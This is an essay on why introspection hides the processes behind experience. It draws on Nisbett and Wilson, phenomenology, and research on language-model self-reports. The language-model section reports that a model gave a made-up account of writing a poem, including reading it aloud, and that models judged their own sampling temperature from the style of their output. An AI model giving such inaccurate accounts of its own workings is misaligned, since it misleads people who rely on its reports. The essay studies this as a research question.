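# The limits of introspection: why experience hides the processes behind it, and how far self-reports can be trusted

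## What a self-report can be right or wrong about

Introspection is a way of learning about one's own current or very recent mental states that other people cannot use. Philosophers have often treated the knowledge it gives as the most secure anyone has, and the first experimental psychologists based their science on it. Later psychologists have trusted it much less, especially when people explain their own behaviour. The dispute now extends to language models, the programs behind chatbots, which also give fluent explanations of how they reached an answer. A "self-report" is any statement that a person or a system makes about its own states, reasons or processes, whatever the statement's source.

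Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, repeat an example of the limits of introspection that the psychologist George Miller gave in 1962. When people are asked for their mother's maiden name, the answer comes to mind at once. If they are then asked how they found it, they can usually say only that it came to them. They can report the name, which is a product, but not the process, which is whatever search of memory produced it. Miller thought this was true of thinking in general, and that what appears in consciousness is "the result of thinking, not the process of thinking".

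An acquaintance of Nisbett and Wilson believed he could explain how he had recalled his mother's maiden name. He said he had first thought of his uncle's surname and knew that his mother had been born with the same name. But he mistook an intermediate product for the process itself, since his explanation leaves out how his uncle's surname came to mind.

Nisbett and Wilson point out that people are stumped by questions about how they remember and perceive, but answer easily when asked why they like a friend or took a job. Either they can observe the processes behind liking and choosing but not those behind memory, or the easy answers come from somewhere else. This question was still open in 1977. Miller and the other psychologists who doubted that anyone can observe the processes behind liking and choosing had cited no data on judgement or choice, as Nisbett and Wilson concede. They had extrapolated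 from perception and memory.

### Five kinds of report

Someone who goes out to dinner might make all of these statements about herself in one evening.

| What she reports | Example | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| A present experience | "My mouth is burning." | She feels no burning at the time. |
| A step of thought held in mind | "For the tip, I took a tenth and added half of that." | Other figures went through her head, or none did. |
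| A lasting preference | "I like Thai food." | Over many meals she neither seeks it out nor enjoys it. |
| The cause of a choice | "I picked this place because of its reviews." | She would have picked it without the reviews. |
| The mechanism of perception or memory | "I recognised the waiter by his nose." | Her visual system relied on other features. |

Experiences, steps of thought and preferences are products in Miller's sense. Causes and mechanisms belong to the process.

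Being right about one of these is weak evidence of being right about another, because the two reports may come from quite different procedures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) warns against assuming that a single mechanism underlies everything people introspect. For example, people answer "Do you think marijuana should be legalised?" by thinking about marijuana, much as they would answer "Should marijuana be legalised?", but they don't weigh up arguments to find out whether their mouth is burning.

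Self-reports about causes face a separate difficulty, which has little to do with how closely people attend to their own minds. On the usual reading of "because", the diner's remark about the reviews implies something about what would have happened if she had not read them. An experimenter can show the reviews to half of a large group, withhold them from the rest, and compare the choices. The diner cannot make that comparison by attending to her single choice, however carefully she does so.

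Philosophers generally accept that introspection cannot reach mechanisms such as early visual processing or the detection of speech sounds. Nisbett and Wilson think it would be absurd to ask a person how much they had relied on the convergence of parallel lines in judging a distance. But the boundary between what introspection can and cannot reach is a little blurred. Sackur (2026), in *Introspection*, cites experiments in which people could report some intermediate operations, such as where their attention went during a visual search. He considers it unsettled whether this ability lies on a continuum with the self-knowledge that social psychologists study.

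The kinds of self-report also differ in how far anyone can check them. When people report the cause of a choice, the experimenter has an independent measure to compare with the report. For pain, doctors have no behavioural or physiological measure that they generally accept over the patient's word. Timed word-sorting tests are one alternative to self-reports of attitudes, but researchers disagree about whether those tests measure attitudes. So reports about experience may have a good reputation partly because errors in them are hard to detect. They look less reliable where critics have found a way to check them. For example, several philosophers and psychologists argue that most people are badly wrong about their own peripheral vision, because they think they see a broad area clearly when the clear region covers one or two degrees and moves about quickly.

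Psychologists have tended to rely on a distinction between reports of causes and reports of attitudes. In many of the experiments that discredit people's reports of causes, the researchers accept the same people's reports of their attitudes. The philosopher Peter Carruthers doubts that the two can be separated this way. A shopper who wrongly says she chose a pair of stockings because she thought it was the softest is mistaken about the cause of her choice, but she may also never have judged it the softest. This worry seems fair for judgements that people report only when explaining something. It applies less to "I like Thai food", because a person can act on that liking for years.

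### Accuracy, dependence and access

Three questions about a self-report are easy to confuse. Is it accurate? Would it have been different if the state it describes had been different? Does it draw on anything that an outsider with the same public evidence lacks? Philosophers call this last advantage privileged access. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) illustrate it with hunger in *In-Context Neurofeedback*. You know that you are hungry without watching yourself, whereas others have to rely on your face, your words or a physiological measurement.

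A self-report can be accurate without depending on the state it describes. Nisbett and Wilson discuss studies in which clinical psychologists diagnosed patients from personality test scores, and stockbrokers judged the soundness of shares from financial indicators. Both groups then stated how heavily they had relied on each item. The weights they reported differed seriously from those that a statistical analysis recovered from their judgements, but almost all the studies found some correspondence. Nisbett and Wilson don't credit introspection for this correspondence, because these professions teach their members which factors ought to count. A clinician could probably have recited the weights before seeing a single case, and would presumably have recited the same ones if she had drifted away from the rules without noticing. They suggest a control that the studies lacked, which is to ask a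 stockbroker what weights his neighbour uses and see whether those predict the stockbroker's own judgements as well as the weights he reports for himself.

A self-report can also depend on the state it describes without the person having privileged access to that state. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) describes an imagined case in which an experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. He reads it and correctly reports that he has a fever. If his temperature had been normal, he would have reported that instead. But anyone else in the room could have read the same thermometer, and few people would call what he did introspection.

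Access to an experience does not guarantee an accurate report of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia develops a comparison from the philosopher Crispin Wright, in which one person in a room is looking into a kaleidoscope. She is the obvious person to ask about the pattern, but she may be colour-blind without knowing it, or see eightfold symmetry when the others, who know how the kaleidoscope is built, can be sure it is sixfold.

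A person can explain her own behaviour better than an outsider could and still have no access to the process behind it. Nisbett and Wilson's example is a man who knows that he generally loathes strangers who slap him on the back. He will explain his irritation at such a stranger better than an onlooker would, because he knows how he has reacted in the past. This complicates the observer test, which compares a self-report with the guess of an informed outsider. A more accurate self-report is evidence of private information, but that information may be something as ordinary as knowledge of past reactions.

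### How the dispute began

In 1830 the French philosopher Auguste Comte raised an objection that writers on introspection spent the rest of the century answering. "The thinker cannot divide himself into two", he wrote; if the mind is busy reasoning, there is no second mind to watch it. William James quotes the passage at length in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). The objection is narrower than often supposed. Comte allowed that people might observe their own passions, since he believed that the passions and the observing intellect had separate organs, but he thought nobody could observe their own reasoning as it happened. According to *Comte and Psychology*, he wanted psychologists to study the structure of the brain, or the products of the mind in a people's culture and history.

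John Stuart Mill replied that one can study an act of thought a moment later, while the memory is fresh. James thought this mostly right, but he noted that naming or classifying a feeling puts one in a different state, so saying "I feel angry" takes away some of the anger's force. He concluded that introspection is difficult and fallible, as all observation is. Among its failures he listed one that psychologists took up much later: "Who knows, of many actions, for what motive they were done?"

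Laboratory psychologists of the time hoped to overcome the difficulty through training. In Germany, Wilhelm Wundt reportedly disregarded observers with fewer than 50,000 practice trials, and Edward Titchener wrote a 1,600-page training manual for American students. They succeeded mainly with judgements about simple sensations, such as the smallest difference a person can notice between two stimuli, or the dimensions along which colours vary. They failed to settle whether imageless thought exists, meaning thought with no picture, sound or other sensory element. Sackur explains that both camps regarded this as a matter for observation, but each had only its own introspections as evidence against the other's. In *Psychology as the Behaviorist Views it*, Watson (1913) used the stalemate to argue against introspection as a method. He wrote that when chemists cannot reproduce a result, they suspect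 the apparatus or the purity of the materials, whereas psychologists blamed the observer's training. He proposed behaviourism, which confined psychology to stimuli and responses and dropped all mention of mental states.

By the 1920s introspection had lost its place as psychology's main method. The cognitive psychologists who displaced behaviourism from the 1950s onward studied inner processes again but still distrusted reports about them, and introspection became a respectable subject again only in the early 2000s. Researchers now mostly treat a self-report as something for their theory to explain. Where it conflicts with the best model built from behavioural and neural evidence, they favour the model. Behaviourists had rejected reports of both reasoning and experience, although the earlier complaints about the two were different. Comte objected to the observation of reasoning, whereas the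 dispute over imageless thought concerned what people experience, which philosophers have usually considered the safest thing to report.

### What a language model is

A language model is a program that continues text. It takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. A setting called the sampling temperature controls how often the software picks a less likely token. The model computes the probabilities using its weights, which are typically billions of numbers. Developers set the weights by training, which adjusts them little by little so that the model gets better at predicting a very large body of text.

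The model processes its input through a stack of layers, each of which produces long lists of numbers called activations. The weights stay the same from one conversation to the next, but the activations are new for every text. Aoki and colleagues treat activations as the counterpart of brain activity, except that researchers can read all of them and also alter them. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) adds a pattern that represents a known concept to the activations, then asks the model what it notices. An experimenter can thus test directly whether a report depends on an internal state, which is very hard to do with a person.

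Fine-tuning is further training, usually on a much smaller set of chosen examples, that changes an existing model's weights. Developers use it, among other methods, to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant with a certain manner, and it also affects self-reports. Lindsey compared commercial versions of Anthropic's Claude models with variants that Anthropic had trained from the same base models to avoid refusing requests. Some of the older commercial versions were reluctant to take part in introspective exercises, and their less reluctant variants did better. A poor score may therefore reflect what training has taught a model to say about itself, as well as what it can detect.

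Many recent models also write out step-by-step reasoning before they answer. The model computes each new token from the text so far, including these steps, so they can influence the answer. In this way they resemble steps of thought held in mind, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers have asked whether such reasoning traces count as self-reports. The trace is only part of the process, since the model computes every token in it with a new pass through all its layers. Whether the written steps produced the answer is a question about causes.

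A model can imitate the many human descriptions of thinking in its training text. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Gemini Pro 1.5, a Google model, for a short poem about elephants and an account of how it wrote the poem. The account listed six stages, and in the last the model claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it had no means of doing. Training can also produce true self-reports without introspection. Lindsey observes that a model may correctly call itself "a transformer-based language model" (the transformer is the standard design) simply because its developers trained it to.

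Privileged access is harder to define for a model than for a person, because anyone who holds the weights can inspect every activation. Aoki and colleagues deal with this by limiting the outsider to the model's input and output texts. Song and colleagues say a model introspects if it can find out about its internal states more reliably than a third party could with the same amount of computation or less. Comșa and Shanahan set a weaker standard, requiring only that a report be accurate and causally linked to the state it describes. They therefore accept as minimal introspection a case in which a model inferred its own sampling temperature from the text it had written. Song and colleagues repeated the test with four other models and varied the kind of sentence they requested. The models judged their temperature by the style of the sentence, as any reader could have done. They nearly always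 reported a high temperature when asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low one when asked for a "factual" sentence, more or less regardless of the real setting.

### The main positions

The philosophers Maurice Merleau-Ponty and Drew Leder hold that perception has to conceal the organs that carry it out, because we attend to the world through them. Nisbett and Wilson hold that people have little or no direct access to the causes of their behaviour and infer them, much as an onlooker would, from common beliefs about cause and effect. Some theorists add that a mind may work well enough, and perhaps better, without a detailed view of its own workings. The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon defend self-report, arguing that people describe their thoughts accurately during a task or straight after it. Hurlburt (1990), in *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend The Introspection Controversy*,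 makes a similar case for descriptions of a single moment that leave out why it occurred. Other philosophers reject the terms of the argument because they think a person who answers "why did you do that?" is giving her reasons for acting, not a hypothesis about causes.

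## The view that perception must conceal its own organs: Merleau-Ponty and Leder

Phenomenologists are philosophers who study experience by describing it from the point of view of the person having it. Some of them have argued that we necessarily overlook parts of our own bodies when we perceive the world. We see with our eyes, so when we look at a tree, our eyes cannot be part of what we look at. If they are right, we would miss some things in introspection because of the nature of perception, however carefully we observed. The argument is primarily about the body, and it is less clear whether it extends to the processes behind a judgement.

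### Why we cannot walk round our own bodies

In *Phenomenology of Perception* (1945), the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty argues that a person's own body is not an object at all, because he can never turn away from it. Psychologists had long noted this fact but treated it as an odd feature of one object among others. For Merleau-Ponty, we perceive a table as an object because it keeps its structure while our view of it changes. We can walk round it, push it away or leave the room, and it could not be an object for us if it could never be out of sight. We always perceive our own bodies from the same angle, and we cannot leave them and come back.

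Merleau-Ponty argues that this is more than a practical limitation. From his window he can see only the steeple of a church, but he knows he could see all of it from somewhere else. A prisoner at the same window would never see more than the steeple, and it might seem that we are all in the same position with regard to our bodies. Merleau-Ponty rejects this comparison because the window can restrict his view of the church only if he already sees from a particular place, which is where his body is. Having a body makes better and worse views of the church possible, so his relation to his body cannot be one of the worse views.

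Merleau-Ponty then argues that he would need a second body to observe his own. He examines things with his body, by handling them and walking round them. He could examine his first body in the same way with a second, but he would then be unable to observe the second, and adding a third would leave the third unobserved. Whatever is doing the observing is not what he observes on that occasion. Different parts of the body can do the observing at different times, so it doesn't follow that any part is permanently out of reach. Merleau-Ponty grants that he can see the parts of his body far from his head as objects. Nearer the eyes he finds a gap, bordered by the tip of his nose and the rims of his eye sockets.

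Merleau-Ponty argues that a mirror does not fill this gap. He can see his eyes in a three-sided mirror, but they are the eyes of someone inspecting himself. He glimpses the look he has when looking at other things only when a mirror in the street catches him by surprise. He also holds that observing a thing means being able to change our viewpoint while the thing stays where it is, and a reflection moves whenever he does. This part of the argument seems weak. A film of him taken the day before would not move with him, and it would show him exactly how he looks when absorbed in something else. The film would still leave out the seeing itself, but that is true of a film of anyone.

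The example of the hands is more persuasive. Suppose your right hand is exploring a tabletop and you touch that hand with your left. With your left hand you feel bones, muscle and skin at one spot. Until you turned your attention to your right hand, you were feeling the table through it. If you press your palms together, either hand can do the touching, but according to Merleau-Ponty neither is touching and touched at the same time. He describes the hands as alternating between these roles, and says we recognise the hand we are touching as the one about to touch. Psychologists had spoken instead of "double sensations", as if we felt two things side by side.

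Readers who try this may find the switch less clean than he describes, with one role in the foreground and the other still faintly present. His conclusion that the body "is neither tangible nor visible insofar as it is what sees and touches" allows for this, because "insofar as" limits the claim to the body in its role as perceiver.

### The blind spot

Merleau-Ponty made a stronger claim fifteen years later, in the working notes for *The Visible and the Invisible* (1968). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Maurice Merleau-Ponty*, he was still working on the book when he died, and it appeared in French in 1964. In a note of May 1960 he compares consciousness to the retina. The nerve fibres that carry the retina's signals to the brain meet at a point where they leave no room for light-sensitive cells, so the eye is blind at a point its vision depends on. Consciousness,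 he writes, likewise fails to see whatever in it prepares it to see everything else, and "it is because it is consciousness that it does not see". Among the things it fails to see, he includes the fact that it has a body and belongs to the world it perceives.

The anatomy illustrates this claim but doesn't support it. The blind spot is an accident of the vertebrate eye. An octopus has none, because its nerve fibres run behind the retina. People can also find their own blind spot in a minute with one eye closed and two marks on a sheet of paper. This would not have troubled Merleau-Ponty. In another note of that month he imagines someone objecting that the gap between what sight and touch give us is simply a fact about our receptors. He doesn't deny it, but says that "these facts have no explicative power", since he thought no physical account could explain experience. Anyone who disagrees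 with him about that can defend the claim only with the argument about the second body.

Merleau-Ponty's notes distinguish what we happen not to see from what we could not see. His eyes are invisible to him only in fact, and other people can see them for him. But he thinks that in principle he cannot witness his own movement, because however far he walks, he never moves away from himself. He also understands perceiving as a kind of moving, so a perceiver has no fixed position from which to watch himself perceive. He adds that what he can never touch in himself, other people don't touch either. This claim is unusual, because most critics of introspection assume that a suitably equipped outsider could find what the person misses.

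Merleau-Ponty would have refused to treat the blind spot as an early version of Miller's distinction between the product of thinking and the process. In an earlier note he criticises physiologists who build perception out of hidden nervous events, and psychologists who build it out of unconscious mental ones. He says both groups encourage the false idea that "we exist on a sea of processes of which we know nothing". He thought that the structures that guide us lie between our acts and our aims, rather than behind the acts. For him, then, what goes unnoticed is something we live through in everything we do.

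This is plausible for the hand on the table but harder to accept for the mother's maiden name. Some process finds the name, but it is difficult to say what part of the search a person experiences.

### Attending from one thing to another

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, described many of the same facts in terms of attention. His example in *The Structure of Consciousness* (1965) is a pair of stereoscopic photographs, taken from points a few inches apart. When we look at them through a viewer, one with each eye, we see a single scene in depth. We also see the photographs, since the depth comes from the slight differences between them, but only as clues to the scene. Polanyi says we have *focal* awareness of the scene and *subsidiary* awareness of the photographs, and that we attend *from* the photographs *to* the scene. If we take the photographs out of the viewer and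 look at them directly, the scene loses its depth.

The clues differ in how easily we can turn our attention to them. In *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (1966), Polanyi describes looking at one's own finger through a pinhole in a sheet of paper. As the finger moves towards the eye, it appears to swell, which it normally does not. The paper hides the finger's surroundings, which must normally help to keep its apparent size constant. Polanyi calls these surroundings marginal clues because we could look at them directly. He calls other clues, such as the contraction of the eye muscles and the stirrings of the inner ear, subliminal because he thinks we cannot experience them in themselves.

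In this scheme, we know our own body almost entirely by relying on it to attend to something else. Polanyi cites Merleau-Ponty for the contrast between the body as we feel it and the body as others see it, and redescribes this as the difference between attending from a thing and looking at it. We can learn to rely on tools in the same way. Someone feeling his way with a stick in the dark at first notices jerks against his palm, but with practice he feels the objects at the far end.

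Turning our attention to the things we were relying on can disrupt what we are doing. If we repeat a word several times while attending to our lips and tongue, it loses its meaning. A pianist who concentrates on his fingers can paralyse himself. The tightrope walker Blondin, whose memoirs Polanyi cites, said he would lose his balance at once if he thought directly about keeping it. But Polanyi says that the loss of meaning is hardly ever complete, and that alternating between attending to a thing and relying on it can make it more meaningful than it was. A pianist who practises the fingering of a hard passage and then goes back to the music would be an example.

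Polanyi also argues that a physiologist who had mapped everything that happens in a seeing man's eyes and brain would still not see what the man sees. The physiologist looks at these events, whereas the man attends from them to the object. If the man could watch his own nervous system in a mirror, he would see no more than the physiologist does. A person might one day get complete information about the processes in his own brain, but he would get it by observing them from outside, as anyone else could, and not by introspection.

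A person can also have subsidiary awareness of something and be unable to report it. A cyclist who tips to one side has to steer into a curve on that side, with a radius proportional to the square of his speed divided by the angle of his tilt. Hardly any cyclist could state this rule, and hearing it would not help a beginner. As Polanyi points out, a person may be entirely wrong about how he stays upright and still cycle without difficulty.

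### Leder's three forms of absence

Drew Leder, an American philosopher with medical training, builds on the from-to structure in *The Absent Body* (1990) to explain why people are so often oblivious to their bodies. He finds that they are oblivious in more than one way.

Leder calls the first way ecstatic, from the Greek for standing outside oneself, because the sensing and moving body directs us away from itself. Verissimo (2017), in *Modes of body absence and presence based on bodily sensorimotor telos*, explains Leder's account with a man who passes a bookshop and notices a title in the window. The man's eyes don't appear in what he sees because he is seeing with them, which Leder calls focal disappearance. His ears go unnoticed too, but only because he has no use for them at that moment, and Leder calls this background disappearance. If the man caught his reflection in the window, he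 could study his eyes as objects or go on seeing with them, but Leder thinks he still could not see his own gaze.

Recessive disappearance is the absence of the inner organs from experience, and Leder's main example is digestion. Someone chewing an apple can taste it, feel its texture and decide whether to swallow. Moments after she swallows, it has passed out of her experience and control. Her stomach and pancreas digest it over the following hours without her noticing or deciding anything, unless something goes wrong. The eye goes unnoticed because she attends from it to what she sees, but she does not perceive anything by means of her pancreas.

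Svenaeus (2024), in *Healing the body or the whole world*, credits Leder with bringing this silent inner body into phenomenology, after Merleau-Ponty and Jean-Paul Sartre had largely ignored it. Merleau-Ponty did write that he entrusts an almost impersonal existence with keeping him alive, but he gave the idea much less importance than Leder does.

Leder's third term, "dys-appearance", uses the Greek prefix for "bad" or "difficult" and describes the body coming back to notice as an obstacle. A tennis player running for a ball attends to the ball, her opponent and the far corner of the court, while relying on her ankle to get there. If she turns that ankle, it becomes nearly all she can think about, and the court matters only as a distance she will have to limp across.

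She knows where it hurts, but to find out what she has torn she will need a doctor and perhaps a scan. Merleau-Ponty makes a related point about the sentence "I have a pain in my foot". The speaker is saying where the pain is, not that his foot causes it, and the location is part of the pain as he feels it. A report of pain can be as secure as any report we make and still give no information about the mechanism behind the pain.

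Leder uses these absences to explain why Descartes's division of mind from body has lasted. In his view, dualism draws on experiences everyone has. When we think or look without trouble, no organ seems to be involved, and when we do notice the body, it is often in our way, so it is natural to conclude that thinking needs no body. If Leder is right, philosophers have made a large-scale mistake about introspection by inferring that no organ is at work because they notice none.

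### Is the body really absent?

The philosophers Dan Zahavi and Dorothée Legrand think that talk of the body's absence is exaggerated. Zahavi holds that every experience includes some awareness of itself, even without reflection, and Legrand has argued that part of this awareness is bodily. On this view, we tacitly feel our bodies all the time. Someone reaching for a cup feels herself reaching even though she pays no attention to her arm.

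They can find support in the texts that Leder builds on. Merleau-Ponty says that his body remains on the margins of all his perceptions. He discusses amputees who try to walk on a phantom leg and are not discouraged when they fall. He suggests that they can treat the leg as real because people don't need to perceive their limbs clearly to start moving, only to sense vaguely that they are available. Polanyi also warns that subsidiary awareness is not the same as subconscious awareness.

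Leder can reply by pointing to his own wording. He writes that the body "tends to disappear from explicit awareness", and according to Verissimo he describes what remains as a mixture of presence and absence. Zahavi accepts much of Leder's description. Verissimo cites a book by Zahavi and Shaun Gallagher for the point that the perceiving body effaces itself in favour of the things we perceive. So on the ordinary case, Leder and Zahavi seem to differ more in emphasis than about the facts.

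Skilled movement is a more serious difficulty. Legrand's cases include dancers, who can attend to how they are moving and keep dancing. If attention to the body always drew attention away from the world, a dancer who thought about the line of her back should lose track of her partner, much as Blondin expected to lose his balance. Perhaps she switches very quickly between the two, as Polanyi's account would allow. But it seems at least as likely that training lets people attend to both at once, and that the competition Polanyi describes is worst for people without that training.

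People in chronic pain also have to find some way of attending to their bodies. Leder has chronic back pain himself, and his later book *The Healing Body* (2024) sets out twenty strategies for living with pain and illness. Svenaeus describes how Leder groups them into ways of escaping the body, such as ignoring it or treating it as an object, and ways of embracing it, such as listening to it or befriending it. The two kinds can conflict, since it is hard to both ignore a pain and listen to it, and Leder thinks escape is sometimes healthier. The book allows that people can benefit from deliberately attending to their bodies, a possibility that *The Absent Body* is easily read as leaving out.

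It also introduces a "transparent body" that is open to the world and to other people. Bacon (2024) argues that this openness need not begin with distancing ourselves from the body, and uses breathing to show how we can keep the body in the foreground and remain connected to our surroundings. The boundary between the ecstatic and the recessive body is also not sharp, because breathing goes on unnoticed like digestion, yet anyone can attend to it and slow it down.

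If Zahavi and Legrand are right that we always feel our bodies a little, that would change less about self-reports than one might expect. The cyclist presumably feels his balance the whole time but still cannot say how he keeps it.

### How to describe what experience leaves out

Phenomenologists rely on describing experience, which raises the question of how they could know that experience leaves something out. *Beyond the Fringe*, an essay that draws on James, Polanyi and Leder, concedes that the body's absence from experience seems extremely difficult to analyse, but proposes to describe this absence by its place in the whole field of consciousness.

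For things we could attend to but don't, a fairly good method is to compare experience before and after a shift of attention. If you rest a hand on a table, you notice that the surface is smooth and cold. If you then attend to the hand, you notice a pressure that you would not have mentioned a moment earlier. Polanyi's pinhole goes further and is close to an experiment. It removes certain clues and the finger looks different, so those clues were contributing even though nobody was looking at them. A sceptic could say that the pressure only began when you attended to it, but that reply is much harder to make about the pinhole.

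Comparisons of this kind don't help with the inner organs. Leder knows about the pancreas from medicine, and when he says that its work is absent from experience, he is comparing a first-person description with what physiologists have found by other means. That seems reasonable, but a phenomenologist could not have done it from experience alone.

Merleau-Ponty says that being a mind is not enough to know one, and that we gain this knowledge as we gain any other, through our relations with other people. He adds that he is not recommending a return to introspective psychology. He draws on clinical cases throughout, including patients who ignore a paralysed arm. They avoid situations in which they would discover the paralysis, and from this he infers that in some sense they know about it, a conclusion they could not have reached themselves by looking inward.

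Whether we feel the body faintly or not at all when we aren't attending to it is harder to settle. Each side consults its own experience, as both camps did in the dispute over imageless thought, and a researcher who asks people what they feel in their feet directs their attention there by asking.

### From organs to judgements

The examples so far involve three different obstacles, and they have different remedies.

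| Why we don't notice it | Example | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Standpoint: we are in the wrong place to see it | Our own eyes | A mirror, a film, another person |
| Attention: we are attending from it to something else | The pressure of a stick against the palm | Turning our attention to it |
| Depth: it never enters experience in a form we could attend to | The work of the pancreas | Instruments and inference, but no effort of our own |

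The diner in the earlier example says she chose a restaurant because of its reviews. Standpoint accounts for a little of what she may be missing, since a friend might notice that she always chooses somewhere close to home. But she could find that pattern herself in a list of the places she has been to, and the list wouldn't show what went on in her when she made those choices.

Attention explains more of what experience hides. Merleau-Ponty says that we project our practical intentions onto the objects around us, which then seem to have existed before those intentions and independently of them. If the diner is hungry, she may notice only how good the menu looks. Her hunger is part of what makes it look good, but she attends from it to the menu. In this case she can correct herself by stopping to consider how hungry she is. This account of attention is probably the phenomenologists' most useful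 idea for anyone interested in judgement, because it suggests why people would describe what they chose when asked how they chose it.

Inattention is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because Wundt's and Titchener's trained observers did not get much beyond simple sensations. People who try to catch themselves remembering their mother's maiden name learn nothing more about how they do it, however often they try. The process of remembering is therefore much more like the pancreas, which we cannot perceive by attending to it, than like the stick, which we can.

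In some cases it is hard to tell whether attention could reveal the hidden process. Polanyi describes a 1949 experiment in which Lazarus and McCleary briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The participants soon showed signs of expecting a shock when those syllables appeared, but when questioned they could not identify them. Another psychologist, Eriksen, disputed the result for some years and then, by Polanyi's account, confirmed it. The syllables were visible, and participants who knew what to look for might have worked out which ones preceded a shock, so perhaps attention would have been enough. Or perhaps they would only have discovered the rule as an onlooker could, and the process that had produced their expectation would have stayed hidden.

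If depth is the better description of processes like remembering a name, the phenomenologists haven't shown that these processes must be hidden. The argument about the second body applies only to what we perceive *with*, while we are perceiving with it. It doesn't imply that the pancreas or a search of memory has to be imperceptible. There may be good reasons why a mind would work this way, but they would have to come from an account of how minds are built.

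The comparison with digestion also doesn't explain why people so readily give reasons for their choices. A diner with no training in biology will say that she has no idea how she digests an apple, but she will tell you at once why she chose the restaurant. If the process behind her choice is as hidden from her experience as digestion is, we would expect her to have no answer to that question either.

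## The view that people infer the causes of their own behaviour

According to Nisbett and Wilson, the diner infers the reason for her choice rather than observing the process behind it. She considers what would make a person pick a restaurant, finds good reviews a sensible reason, and remembers that she read some. This may feel to her like looking inward, but anyone who knew about the reviews could have reasoned the same way. She has no such ready explanation for how she digests an apple, so she admits that she doesn't know.

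"Telling More Than We Can Know" (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) argues for three conclusions. First, people often cannot report accurately how a particular stimulus, meaning anything in the situation that might act on them, affected a judgement or choice. Second, when they try, they may rely on theories about cause and effect that they already held, without consulting any memory of the process. Third, their reports are sometimes correct, because the theory they apply happens to fit the case. The argument needs this third conclusion because people are often right about why they did something, and a theory that made them always wrong would be easy to dismiss.

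### Changing one's mind without noticing

Nisbett and Wilson drew much of their evidence from research on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort that people supposedly feel when they have done something unpleasant for no good reason. According to the theory, they relieve it by deciding that the thing was not so unpleasant. In one experiment, the psychologist Philip Zimbardo and his colleagues gave people painful electric shocks during a learning task and then asked them to go through it again. They told some participants that the research was very important and gave others little reason beyond the experimenter's curiosity. Those given the weaker reason learned faster the second time, and their skin reacted less to the shocks, as if the shocks now seemed milder. Yet they did not rate the shocks as significantly less painful. When Zimbardo pointed out that they had learned faster, a typical reply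 was that he must have turned the shock down.

People can also change an opinion without knowing it. In 1973 Goethals and Reckman asked high school students for their views on thirty social issues, including busing children to racially integrate schools. A week or two later they brought together groups of three who agreed about busing, and added a fourth student secretly supplied with arguments for the other side. Most of the students who had favoured busing ended up against it. The researchers then asked them to recall their original opinions and warned them that their answers would be checked. These students remembered having opposed busing all along, and on average they remembered stronger opposition than did the students who really had opposed it. None of them said that the discussion had changed their position.

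Someone who doesn't know that her opinion has changed can hardly report what changed it. But this is a failure of memory at least as much as of introspection. A student might have noticed her opinion changing during the discussion and forgotten this by the end.

Nisbett and Wilson could find only one published account of what participants in such experiments said about their own thinking, so they asked colleagues. Zimbardo replied that he had routinely asked people why they behaved as they did, but could not remember anyone describing anything like the process in the theory. Elliot Aronson had asked occasionally and found the answers very disappointing. Three other researchers still had the figures to compare participants' reported feelings with their behaviour, and in each case the correlation was close to zero. Letters about old interviews are weak evidence, but these carry some weight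 because their writers would have liked a different result.

Nisbett had also interviewed participants himself, in a study where he and Stanley Schachter asked people to take a series of steadily stronger shocks. Some people first swallowed a dummy pill that would supposedly cause palpitations, trembling and butterflies in the stomach, the usual effects of being shocked. The researchers expected these people to blame the pill for their symptoms and so tolerate more shock. They took four times as much current as people who could blame only the shock. Asked why, one participant gave a typical answer: he had built radios at thirteen or fourteen and had perhaps got used to shocks. Only three of the twelve said that they had connected their symptoms with the pill. The others typically found the theory interesting and thought it was probably true of many people, but not of themselves.

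Most of what these men said could have been accurate. They told the interviewer that they had been too worried about the shock to think about the pill, and there is no reason to doubt this as a report of their thoughts. The remark about the radios is different because it proposes a cause.

### Tests with ordinary judgements

In 1931 the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a laboratory ceiling and asked people to tie the ends together. The cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. People easily found some solutions, such as lengthening a cord with an extension lead, but most missed the hardest one, tying a weight to a cord and swinging it like a pendulum. After several minutes, Maier casually set one of the cords moving. People typically thought of the pendulum within 45 seconds. When he asked how the idea had come to them, they said things like "It just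 dawned on me", and one participant, a psychology professor, described an image of monkeys swinging from trees. Even when questioned persistently, fewer than a third mentioned the moving cord.

Maier found that another hint, twirling a weight on a cord, did not help people solve the problem. Yet when he gave some participants this hint before the real one, all of them said that it had helped and denied that the moving cord had played any part. So the people who correctly mentioned the moving cord may only have been naming the most likely cause they could remember. The twirled weight may have contributed something once the cord had moved, since the solution needs both a weight and a swing, but that would not explain why people denied that the moving cord had helped.

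Nisbett and Wilson then ran their own series of small studies. They chose routine judgements and made sure participants had noticed both the stimulus and their own response. They mostly used verbal stimuli, so that nobody would fail to report an influence just because it was hard to put into words.

In one study, 81 male psychology students memorised a list of word pairs, some of which were meant to bring a particular word to mind later. For example, a student who had learned "ocean-moon" might be more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. All eight of these pairs made the target answer more common, on average doubling its frequency from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but when the researchers asked why they had given each answer, they almost never mentioned the word pairs. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their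 mothers used it, or that they liked the box. When the researchers asked directly about the word pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably affected their answers.

The best-known result was discovered by accident. The researchers had been trying, without success, to influence shoppers with the smell of garments laid out in a row when they noticed that people favoured whatever lay on the right. This happened when 378 passers-by judged four different nightgowns, and again when 52 judged four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People chose the right-most stockings almost four times as often as the left-most. No shopper volunteered position as a reason, and virtually all denied it when asked, usually with "a worried glance at the interviewer". Critics have since argued that the researchers asked about the wrong thing, because position may have affected choices through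 the shoppers' own comparisons of quality.

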